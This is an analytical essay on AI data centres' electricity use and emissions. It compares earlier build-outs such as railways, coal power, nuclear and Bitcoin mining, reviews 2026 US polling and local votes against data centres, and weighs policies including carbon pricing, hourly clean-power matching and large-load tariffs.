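Some economists think fear played a much larger role. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* finds that the 1986 disaster in Soviet Ukraine slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide, mostly by lengthening construction delays in democracies. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that the study puts the loss at 389 plants and, because countries burned more fossil fuel instead, 318 million years of human life. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the United States could have avoided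 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths if its reactor fleet had kept growing after Three Mile Island.

Both totals depend on how many reactors companies would have built without the accidents. The Chernobyl estimate extends the earlier construction trend, and 389 more plants would have nearly doubled the number operating today. American utilities in the 1980s already had more capacity than they could use. So the totals are probably too high, perhaps by a lot, but the direction is right. A country that still wants electricity but doesn't build reactors burns something else, which in the 1980s was often coal. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 estimate that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more early deaths a year.

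Residents may resist a gas plant less than they resisted reactors. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tested whether plants cost more in countries where local governments have more authority, which gives objectors more chances to intervene. The effect was almost exactly zero for gas and oil plants, perhaps because gas is much cleaner than coal and provokes less resistance. Most of the on-site power that companies plan for American data centres would come from gas.

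### The internet's missing coal plants

In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans on the basis of one statistic. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold each year. They predicted that it would grow at least a millionfold in the next five years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, or growing 32-fold in five years. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of their fibre, and WorldCom had gone bankrupt after an accounting fraud. As with the railways, investors lost their money but the network remained, and later companies bought the spare cable cheaply and filled it with traffic.

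At the same time, Peter Huber and Mark Mills made a similar mistake about electricity in "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", which Forbes published on 31 May 1999. They calculated that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data, according to the text in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. A pound of coal generates about one kilowatt-hour, so at that rate loading a typical web page today would use as much electricity as 4,000 of Google's median chat prompts. They also put the internet's share of US electricity at 8% in 1998 and expected it to reach 50% by 2008, according to RMI's summary, in the same document, of the paper behind the article.

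Mills was arguing for building power plants, not warning about pollution. He wrote the paper for the Greening Earth Society, which a coal industry association funded. George W. Bush repeated the 8% figure in a campaign speech in 2000, and investment banks and gas companies used it in reports, according to Bryce in the magazine Interactive Week.

Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led the rebuttal. *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, and the estimate fell by a factor of about eight. A later study by the laboratory found that all the office equipment in the country, whether or not it was connected to the internet, used about 2% of US electricity (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*). The growth that Mills described also did not appear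 in utilities' sales.

Some people still thought Mills had been right too early. A sympathetic article, MasterResource's *Mark Mills* (2009), asked whether he had been a "prophet in his own time". But even in 2025 American data centres used a smaller share of the country's electricity than the 8% he claimed for 1998, although he also counted personal computers. If EPRI's forecast for 2030 is right, data centres will reach his number about three decades late, because of a technology he did not have in mind. A forecast that was right only about the direction was little help to anyone deciding in 1999 whether to build a coal plant that would open in 2005.

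### Cryptocurrency moved, and then one part of it changed

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, relies on computers around the world instead of a bank to check its transactions. In a method called proof of work, the computers compete to guess a number that solves a puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the record and receives new coins. The puzzle gets harder whenever more computing power joins, so better chips don't save energy for long. The people who run the computers, called miners, keep adding machines until the electricity and equipment cost about as much as the coins are worth. Electricity use therefore depends more on Bitcoin's price than on how many people use it.

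At the start of 2021 China hosted more Bitcoin mining than any other country, much of it on coal power and some on seasonal hydropower. In May and June the government and several provinces ordered miners to stop, citing financial risk and energy use. The network's worldwide computing power roughly halved by early July but recovered by the end of the year, because miners had shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some in China had carried on in secret. The ban helped China with its official energy targets but did little to reduce global emissions. It may have increased them, since the miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower and many moved to grids that ran on coal and gas.

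Some of the damage Muller attributes to American cryptocurrency mines came from those machines. In 2022 New York responded with a two-year halt on new permits for fossil-fuel plants that power such mines.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022. Under proof of stake, the network picks participants to add transactions according to how many coins they have deposited, and takes some of the deposit if they cheat. This deters cheating by putting money at risk instead of by making cheating use a lot of electricity. Ethereum's energy use fell by more than 99% almost immediately, and its users noticed very little.

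The change took about seven years of planning. Miners lost out, and some tried to keep a version of the old network going, but few users followed them. Developers and coin holders could decide without a government or a utility. They also had reasons besides the environment, because the new method let them issue fewer new coins. Bitcoin's community has never seriously considered the same change.

### What the six cases support

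| Build-out | Did the demand arrive? | Main harm | Main objectors | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes, too late for investors | Land and homes along the lines | Landowners | Tight credit in 1847 |
| US coal power, 1938–62 | Yes | Fine particles, mostly within 30 miles | City governments, with weak laws | Clean air laws, decades late |
| US freeways, from 1956 | Yes | Noise, dirty air and cut-off streets | Residents of central areas | Hearings and reviews |
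| US nuclear power | Growth fell by more than half | Accident risk, and coal smoke where reactors were missing | Local and national campaigns | Weak demand, high costs and new rules |
| Internet, late 1990s | Yes, too late for investors | Much smaller than forecast | Almost nobody | A stock market crash and better equipment |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Yes | Mostly carbon dioxide | Governments and environmental groups | A ban (moved it) and a redesign (ended it) |

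In none of the six cases did customers give up a useful service because producing it harmed the environment. Railways, fibre and nuclear power ran into trouble because of money or because demand grew more slowly than the builders had assumed. This suggests that disappointing returns are more likely to slow AI than environmental concern among users. It doesn't show that returns will disappoint, since investment booms can pay off, as the railway mania of the 1830s did.

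Objectors had more influence over where things were built than over how much was built. Freeways moved to neighbourhoods with less political power, coal plants to places farther from cities, and Bitcoin miners to other countries. Nuclear power is the main exception, though slowing demand growth and very high interest rates helped its opponents. If AI follows the same pattern, local resistance may matter most when the industry is already short of money.

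The remedies that worked best removed the harm and kept the service. Ethereum's users kept their network, and fabric filters would have let households keep their electricity. For AI, the equivalent comparison is between running it on today's power and running the same AI on cleaner power. Coal shows how long people can wait for a remedy that is already on sale. That wait was partly due to ignorance, which is a weaker excuse now. Muller estimated the damage from data centres while companies were still building them, using a successor to the pollution model behind the 2022 version of the coal study.

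Six cases are too few to show how often build-outs succeed, and these six are not a fair sample. People remember the railways because Britain still uses them. In the 1840s and 1850s American companies also built thousands of miles of plank roads, or wooden highways, and abandoned most of them within about ten years when the planks rotted. Few people now have heard of them. Suppose half of 20 build-outs turned out to be useful, and historians wrote about nine of the ten successes but only three of the failures. A reader of those histories would conclude that three-quarters of build-outs succeed. This bias makes two common arguments much weaker than they sound: that AI must be worth it because railways and electricity were, and that concern about AI's energy use will prove to be a false alarm because concern about the internet's did.

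### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Railways and fibre stayed useful for decades after the crashes that ruined many of their owners. An AI data centre is different because most of its cost is in the computers, which companies replace after several years. If AI investment collapsed, the chips would lose much of their value before anyone found a new use for them, so users would be left with less than Victorian rail passengers were. The buildings, power lines and gas turbines would remain, and the turbines could go on emitting for decades under a different owner.

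The coal study found that the benefits of more electricity eventually ran out, because a home needs connecting only once. AI may not have such a clear limit, since an agent can always do another task, and nobody knows whether that task will be worth much less than the last. Economists could investigate this as Clay and colleagues did, by measuring what people gain as AI spreads instead of assuming the gain per user stays the same.

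Data centres are also easier to move than freeways. A freeway has to pass near the people who will drive on it, while a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. AI resembles Bitcoin in this respect, but it can't do what Ethereum did and replace computing with deposits. Proof of work uses computing only to make cheating expensive, whereas AI needs it to produce answers. Engineers can still reduce how much computing each answer needs.

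The most important difference is where the harm falls. People near a coal plant or a freeway suffered much of the damage themselves, and in the coal study many of them also received the electricity. They had a reason to complain, and falling house prices showed how much the harm mattered to them. Most of the damage from data centres comes from carbon dioxide, and its effects are spread around the world, so local house prices don't reflect them. Residents may well object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on their bills, but a company can often satisfy them by building it somewhere else, where it will emit just as much or more.

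## Can public opposition slow the build-out?

Protests against American freeways moved many more routes than they cancelled. Data centres are easier to move than freeways, so their opponents could have even less effect on the total built. But most Americans now agree with them, and the United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity.

### A year of polling

The research service Heatmap Pro asked American voters four times in 12 months whether they would support or oppose a new data centre near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August. The August 2026 poll covered 2,045 registered voters, who answered online after getting a text message, and had a margin of error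 of 2.3 points.

The wording stayed the same, so the rise is hard to dismiss, but the level of opposition is less certain. A poll of 2,007 adults in the same week of August found only 46% opposed, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centres built. Two other national surveys, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), found levels in between.

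| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Oppose one nearby | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2–18 March | US adults | 71% | About 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| ITIF, 8–12 August | 2,007 adults | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap Pro, 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | 4% strongly |

Much of the gap comes from people who took neither side. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, and 28% of ITIF's took neither side. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 64% in the ITIF poll, about 74% in Gallup's and 81% in Annenberg's. The questions also differed. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for artificial intelligence, which are less popular than those for other purposes.

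Strong opposition varies less between polls. It was 48% in Gallup's survey, 44% in Annenberg's and 45% in a Decision Desk poll that TechRadar (2026) describes, though Heatmap found more than 60% among registered voters. So a little under half of adults are probably strongly opposed, and many of the rest lean against.

Gallup worded its question to match one it has asked about nuclear plants since 2001. In March, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never gone above 63%. The ITIF poll compared ten kinds of local development, and data centres came last, with 20 points more opposition than support. Power plants and other electrical infrastructure ranked just above them, with slightly more support than opposition. Americans would apparently rather live near a gas-fired power plant than a data centre, which is a first hint that air pollution and carbon dioxide aren't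 their main concern.

### Votes, pauses and lost projects

Voters decided 41 local data centre measures on 3 November, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

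These places aren't a fair sample, because opponents had usually organised before the issue reached the ballot. Some of the Illinois votes were also only advisory. Still, several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In a statewide poll a month earlier, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

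The results in statewide races may matter more. Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for pauses on construction. Maine's current governor vetoed such a pause, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Groups funded by AI investors spent millions on the elections, and Ruddock, who sympathises with the opponents, thinks the spending achieved little. But voters had many other reasons to choose these candidates.

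New York's pause on data-centre permits, often described as the first statewide moratorium, covers only some permits and projects. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July stops the state's environmental agency from issuing certain permits for data centres above 50 MW for up to a year while officials prepare a statewide review of their effects. It doesn't cover local permits or applications that the agency had already judged complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Data centres used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care are exempt. In May, pending requests to connect large new loads to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 GW.

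In June the legislature passed a broader bill that would regulate sites as small as 1 MW and treat anything above 20 MW as large. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that on 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk and lawmakers were rallying for it. Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, the Annenberg Public Policy Center notes. A lasting pause there would matter far more than one in New York, because the requests for grid connections are many times larger.

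Most refusals have come from local governments. Heatmap counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centres. According to *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Seattle is the largest city with a moratorium, and activists there began organising before anyone had announced a large project in the city.

Developers also cancelled six projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in May. The figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracking project at the research firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion as blocked or delayed in that quarter, compared with $156 billion for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

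Most of the 75 projects were delayed rather than cancelled, and opposition may not be the only reason for the delays. Up to half of the data centre projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to the data company Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local resistance among the causes. A developer already waiting for a transformer loses little time by also waiting for a zoning hearing, but a tracker of opposition could still count that project as delayed by protest.

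### What opponents object to

In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth objected to the effect on local life, such as traffic or the loss of land. A similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opponents had concerns about AI itself. Gallup's summary doesn't mention climate change.

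Rising energy bills are the top concern when pollsters ask about them directly. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, 67% cited them as a reason to oppose data centres, 59% expected companies to keep the gains from AI for themselves, and about half worried about the local environment (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*). The campaign group Climate Power repeatedly asked respondents which of two issues worried them more. They picked utility costs 64% of the time and energy consumption 59% of the time (Climate Power, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*).

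The polls disagree partly because people who write "uses too much energy" may be thinking of electricity bills, blackouts or carbon dioxide. It's also easier to tick a box about bills than to think of them unprompted. A reasonable ranking would put electricity and water use first, then noise, traffic and land, with emissions well below them. The most widely shared worry about electricity is probably the cost to households.

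Concern for the environment in general is also a good predictor of opposition, so people's stated reasons don't fully explain it. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller between people who did and didn't worry about the cost and availability of energy (73% to 65%). Democrats worry more about the environment and also oppose data centres more strongly, so party loyalty probably explains some of the larger gap.

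Distrust of AI is the hardest motive to rank. The ITIF poll measured support for building more data centres in America and varied their stated purpose. When the purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against, compared with 31% and 33% when it was training AI models. Both kinds of data centre need power and cooling, so concern about resources can't easily explain the difference, unless people assume that AI sites are bigger. An office for an American company's new AI laboratory also had less support than a data centre for banking, although an office uses little electricity or water.

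Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, according to the Annenberg surveys, but the share of people who expected AI to harm the country didn't change significantly (42%, then 39%). Miquel Vila, who runs Data Center Watch, told Fortune that opponents' real objection is to AI, and that they see blocking data centres as a way to stop it. Distrust of AI may help to explain why data centres are less popular than warehouses, but it can't explain why opposition rose so fast in four months. Something about data centres themselves must have changed people's minds, probably rising bills.

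### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and plants, sells 10 TWh, and pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel. It charges 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 for fixed costs and 5 for fuel. If a data centre adds 2 TWh of demand a year and the grid has room for it, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh, and the price falls to about 13.3 cents. But if the utility must spend another $300 million a year on new lines and plants, and the extra demand raises fuel costs to 6 cents, the price rises to about 16.8 cents. Households can therefore gain or lose from the same data centre, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for the new equipment.

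The best evidence that households pay for equipment built for data centres comes from PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, Ohio and several neighbouring states. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects approved there in 2024 solely to connect private data centres. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into charges that all customers pay.

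Virginia's share was $1.9 billion. If the state's roughly 3.4 million households paid all of it over 20 years, each would pay about $28 a year before interest, but businesses will pay part of it. The $1.9 billion covers only the projects approved in one year, and the cost will grow if regulators approve a similar amount every year.

Wholesale prices could matter more. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale electricity costs have more than doubled in residential areas with data centres. If wholesale power makes up 40% of a household's bill and the utility passes on the whole increase, a doubling would raise the bill by 40%. The analysis doesn't show that data centres caused all of this, since gas prices and plant closures also affect wholesale prices. But economists expect prices to rise when demand grows faster than supply, and an IMF model by Bogmans and colleagues projects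 that AI will push prices up, by amounts that depend on how quickly countries can expand supply and transmission.

Bove reports that in most of the United States, data centres have probably affected electricity prices less than storm damage to the grid and utilities' other spending. Some complaints at public meetings are weak evidence that data centres raise bills. At an event in Oneonta, New York, a resident blamed data centres for an electricity bill that had risen from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. Air conditioning could account for much of that difference, since October is mild and July is the height of summer.

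Data centres have probably raised bills in the regions where they cluster and had little effect elsewhere. Opposition has risen across the country, so many people are objecting to an increase they expect, or to one that had other causes. These objections may still be reasonable. A household in a county with no data centres can see what has happened in Virginia, and if it waits until its own bill goes up, the data centre will already be built.

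Opponents' lack of direct experience with data centres is easy to exaggerate, however. According to the headline on Bove's article, only 8% of opponents live near one, but that appears to be the share of people who know for certain that there is one near their home. The Pew Research Center calculates that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. Many people evidently live near one without knowing it, which suggests that most existing data centres cause little trouble. Pew also found that living close to one makes little difference to people's views.

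### Using AI and opposing its buildings

Concern about data centres could reduce demand for AI if it led users to cut back. The Annenberg survey allows a rough check. People who had not used AI in the past month were only slightly more likely to oppose a local data centre (64%) than light or heavy users (both 60%).

If many people avoided AI because of the harm data centres do, non-users should oppose data centres much more than users do, but the gap is only four points. Suppose everyone who avoids AI for this reason opposes local data centres, and other non-users have the same views as users. Then about one non-user in ten avoids AI for this reason. That is roughly 2% of adults, though sampling error means the true share could be anywhere from zero to 6%. This estimate misses people who use AI less but haven't given it up. Even so, AI use grew quickly while opposition to data centres climbed,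 so any boycott must be small.

Only 29% of heavy AI users expect AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users, and the gap remains after allowing for age, party, education and other characteristics. But this goodwill doesn't extend to data centres. Adults under 30 are the most opposed to having one nearby, at 70%. Politicians can't assume that people who depend on AI at work will defend the data centre that runs it, since they can use AI without living near one.

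Users could also pay more for AI that runs on clean power, but there is little evidence on whether they would. The closest is a poll published by America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns for climate action. *Americans receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy* reports that people are much more open to data centres that run on wind and solar power. The poll measures what people would accept near their homes, not what they would pay. In Public First's polling for ITIF, the most popular policies on data centres were about costs, so many people seem to think that somebody else should pay.

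Most people would owe very little for the climate damage from their AI use. By the earlier estimate, ten ordinary chatbot prompts a day do about half a cent of climate damage a month, so almost any voluntary surcharge would cover it. Someone who runs coding agents as heavily as Hausfather would owe about $6 a month. The obstacle to cleaner AI is therefore more likely to be the time it takes to build clean power plants and connect them to the grid than people's unwillingness to pay.

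### Is this an American reaction?

Public First's polling slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call the backlash "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". The firm surveyed several countries earlier in 2026 and found substantially less support for data centres in the United States than in the others. It attributes much of the difference to Democrats, whose support has dropped sharply since January.

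Party politics can't fully explain the opposition, because Republicans have turned against data centres too. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of them opposed a local data centre, and in the Heatmap poll Republican opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points, even though President Trump has publicly criticised communities that reject data centres. If data centres become a partisan issue, some Republicans may drop their opposition, which would make it less widespread but probably no less intense among Democrats.

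Data centres face opposition outside the United States too. Residents of Johor in Malaysia have protested, and governments in Singapore and Ireland have restricted new data centres, largely because of pressure on their power supplies. A national poll can also miss anger in the few places where most of the construction happens. However, companies seem to face less resistance in most other countries, so they could build there if American sites become too hard to get.

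### Fewer data centres, or the same number elsewhere?

Local refusals reduce the total capacity built in America only if they make sites scarcer than servers. Suppose chipmakers can deliver enough AI servers to fill 12 GW of American data centres a year, and developers would have 20 GW of sites with permits and power if no county refused. If counties refuse 5 GW, the servers go into the remaining 15 GW and the total doesn't change. If they refuse 10 GW, there are no sites for 2 GW of servers, and the companies have to wait or build abroad. Opposition may therefore seem to have no effect for a long time and then suddenly start to reduce construction.

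So far, refusals seem mostly to move projects elsewhere. The largest American technology companies are still increasing their spending on data centres. Local opposition doesn't always stop construction even at the original site. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and work started within weeks anyway. Developers also have many other places to consider. Of the roughly 3,100 counties and many thousands of towns in the United States, only about 530 have restrictions, though not every county has enough power or land.

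Enough projects are being disrupted to matter eventually. If the $130 billion for the first quarter includes the computers, then at the IEA's cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt it represents about 3 GW of capacity, or 10 to 13 GW over a year at that pace. Memory makers can support about 25 GW of new AI servers each year, and the American half would be about 12 GW. On that assumption, communities are blocking or delaying data centers about as fast as companies can fill new ones with servers. The build-out has continued because most of the disrupted projects are only late, and because developers propose far more than they will build. Even if nine-tenths of the 230 GW requested in Texas were never built, the remaining 23 GW would hold nearly all the AI servers the world can add in a year.

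State decisions are harder to get around than county ones. A company that loses a zoning vote can try the next county, but not if the whole state has stopped issuing permits, and only a few states have enough spare land and power for the largest sites. New York's order probably does little to the national total, since it lasts a year at most and covers a small part of the requests. Pauses of several years in Texas and Georgia would have a larger effect, because the two states attract so many projects that companies would struggle to find enough sites elsewhere quickly.

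Delay also costs money even when a project survives. Interest accumulates on land and equipment, and a year is a large part of the useful life of chips that companies replace after several years. Companies with plenty of cash can absorb these costs, but delay is more dangerous for firms that rent out AI chips and rely on borrowing, because their lenders are already nervous. If investors cut back, a developer with several partly approved sites will probably drop the ones facing lawsuits first. Opponents can then take some of the credit for cancellations made mostly for financial reasons.

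Refusals that only move a data centre do little for the climate and can even raise emissions. If a county with fairly clean power rejects a project, the developer may build it in a region that burns more coal, much as China's ban on Bitcoin mining pushed miners onto dirtier grids. Complaints about electricity bills can also raise emissions, because the simplest way for a company to show that it isn't raising its neighbours' bills is to build its own power plant, which would usually run on gas. Such a gas plant would emit more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than the American grid does on average.

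## Which policies would change the balance?

A county that refuses a data centre can't decide where the developer goes next or what power the new site will use. National and state governments have more control over both. Some of their policies make each kilowatt-hour less harmful, a few would reduce how much AI people use, and many only move costs from households to companies. Most are recent, and *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of 17 markets by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, finds most rules on grid connections too new to judge. The firm expects data centres to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, nearly twice the IEA's central forecast, so the rules could matter more than the IEA's figures imply.

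### A price on carbon

A carbon price charges power plants for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and their owners pass most of the charge on to customers. The average US grid emits 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the charge would be 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour at $50 a tonne and 6.5 cents at $190. Commercial customers already pay about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. If passed on in full, the higher charge would raise a data centre's electricity bill by about half.

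AI users would hardly notice a 50% rise in electricity prices. The IMF team estimates that electricity made up 1.6% of the expenses of large integrated technology companies in 2023, so the rise would increase their costs by 0.8%. For companies that only run data centres, the increase would be about 7%. At Couch's rate of 75 Wh per dollar spent on Anthropic's models, it would be half a cent per dollar. If AI prices rose by as much as these costs, and demand fell by about 1% for each 1% rise, AI use would fall by between 0.5% and 7%. With energy per task falling tenfold a year and prices falling at the same rate, the increase would be offset in under two weeks.

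The carbon price would have a much larger effect on the choice of power plant. At $190 a tonne, it would add 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of power from an efficient gas plant and 19 cents to coal power, but almost nothing to wind, solar and nuclear power. If round-the-clock clean power costs 5 cents more than gas power without a carbon price, gas would still be cheaper at $50 a tonne, but clean power would be cheaper at $190.

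With a carbon price, grid operators could run existing gas plants ahead of coal plants straight away, but new plants would take years because they have to wait for equipment and grid connections. When Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled higher demand from data centres, the increase barely affected US generating capacity by 2030 and had a larger effect in the 2030s. The firm didn't model a carbon price, but the same delays would slow the response to one.

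The EU, China, California and South Korea use cap-and-trade (Bornstein and Bedi, *AI Cap-and-Trade*, 2026). The government issues allowances to emit, and companies that cut emissions cheaply can sell their spare allowances. Where the total is fixed, as in the EU, a new data centre adds little to emissions from the sectors under the cap, because its demand pushes up the price of allowances and leads other companies to emit less. Governments give many allowances away for free so that companies don't move abroad. These companies still have a reason to cut emissions, since they can sell the allowances they don't use.

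The United States has no national carbon price, and voters dislike the idea. The Slow Boring newsletter post *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* notes that data centres are unpopular too, and proposes taxing the carbon from them alone, at the full global cost of the damage. American companies that used untaxed data centres abroad would pay a penalty. The post prefers a price to a fixed emissions target because new inventions can justify more electricity use. Its example is a hypothetical machine that would prevent all cancer in America but need 100 TWh of new generation. Most people would want to build it, even if gas supplied some of the power.

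A tax on data centres alone would be much weaker than one on the whole economy because it would miss the cars, homes and factories that account for most of the extra warming in Sterman's high-growth scenario. The revenue would go to the US government, while much of the harm falls on hotter and poorer countries. Companies could also avoid some of the tax by signing contracts with existing clean plants, leaving the gas power to other customers.

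Taxing electricity is simpler than taxing carbon. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Bornstein and Bedi describe an earlier proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, equivalent to a carbon price of about $150 a tonne on the average US grid. They object that a flat rate charges a data centre running on wind as much as one running on coal, and that it encourages companies to move. The first objection is serious, because a tax that ignores the power source loses the main benefit of a carbon price and keeps only the small effect on electricity use.

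### Clean power for the same hour and place

Many technology companies already say that clean power covers all their electricity use. Most companies follow the accounting rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which let them match their clean power purchases to their electricity use over a whole year.

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner contracts with a solar farm that generates 240 MW for ten hours a day and nothing for the other fourteen. The farm also produces 2,400 MWh a day, so the company reports 100% clean power. But the data centre uses only 1,000 MWh, or 42% of its daily total, while the farm is generating. If gas plants supply the other 1,400 MWh, they emit about 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

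The yearly figure is fair if the 1,400 MWh of surplus midday solar power lets gas plants elsewhere turn down, which would avoid about 560 tonnes of CO2. It is misleading if the region already has more midday solar power than it can use, because the surplus then only replaces other solar power and avoids no emissions.

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, call this mismatch the timing wedge. In their model, companies build essentially no new renewable plants when they buy certificates separately from the power, and the most when they put clean generation and storage at the data centre. They also compared areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after large AI models came out. Fossil generation near the data centres rose by about as much electricity as 45,000 households use in a year, and wholesale prices rose by up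 to 25% in the worst-affected zone of the PJM grid. The timing is uncertain because companies rarely disclose when and where they train models, and the researchers had verified training information for only four.

Researchers have studied matching in more detail for plants that make hydrogen from water, which also use a lot of electricity. According to the review in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), hourly matching consistently avoided large increases in emissions. Results for yearly matching varied, and in one study it led to higher emissions than making hydrogen from natural gas, the usual method. But hourly matching would cost data centres more than hydrogen plants, because data centres mostly run all day, while a hydrogen plant can stop when the wind drops.

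Where the electricity comes from and whether it is new supply also matter. If a company buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers may buy gas power instead. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) points out that the company's reported emissions then fall while every plant generates as much as before. Microsoft's deal to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island will add supply, because that reactor was closed.

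In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that large companies match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, and buy that power where it could plausibly reach them. The proposal received nearly 1,100 responses, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both changes, especially among companies. Campaign groups and academics were split on hourly matching, but more of them supported the location rule than opposed it. Opponents said that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters said that the current rules don't lead to enough new plants, and some wanted to count only power from recently built ones.

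In July 2026 the organisation's board asked its experts to work on several methods that reflect these views. It plans a second consultation and expects to publish the standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). If the standard lets each company choose its method, many will probably choose the one that gives the lowest emissions figure.

The worry about cost is reasonable for a chain of bakeries, but the proposal exempted most organisations from hourly matching, and the worry is weaker for AI companies. If matched clean power cost 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 0.4 cents per dollar of AI sales at Couch's rate. Other electricity customers may not lose much either, since Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026), in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, find that supplying AI with a larger share of renewables cuts emissions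 and has little effect on electricity prices.

Some companies are moving ahead of the rules. Google now tracks its clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their clean power matches their use hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). This disclosure would help readers interpret reports like Amazon's. The company matched its worldwide energy use with clean power, yet its total emissions rose (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*). Amazon also runs a huge delivery business, so its electricity may account for only part of the rise.

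### Making data centres pay for the grid they need

A large-load tariff is an electricity rate that makes very large customers cover the costs they cause. Ohio's tariff requires data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contracted for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserved 500 MW and used only 200 MW would pay for 425 MW. Under an ordinary rate, other customers could have to pay for much of the unused equipment.

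US regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, and by April 2026, 77 were in force or pending in 36 states, according to Energy Central's *Large load tariffs proliferate as states take more active role*. The terms are getting stricter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle examined 55 tariffs and found that the average minimum contract was five years in those proposed before 2025 and 12 years in newer ones, Utility Dive reports. More utilities also charge a fee for leaving early. Some add a "hold harmless" clause, which makes the customer cover any gap between what it paid and what it cost to serve.

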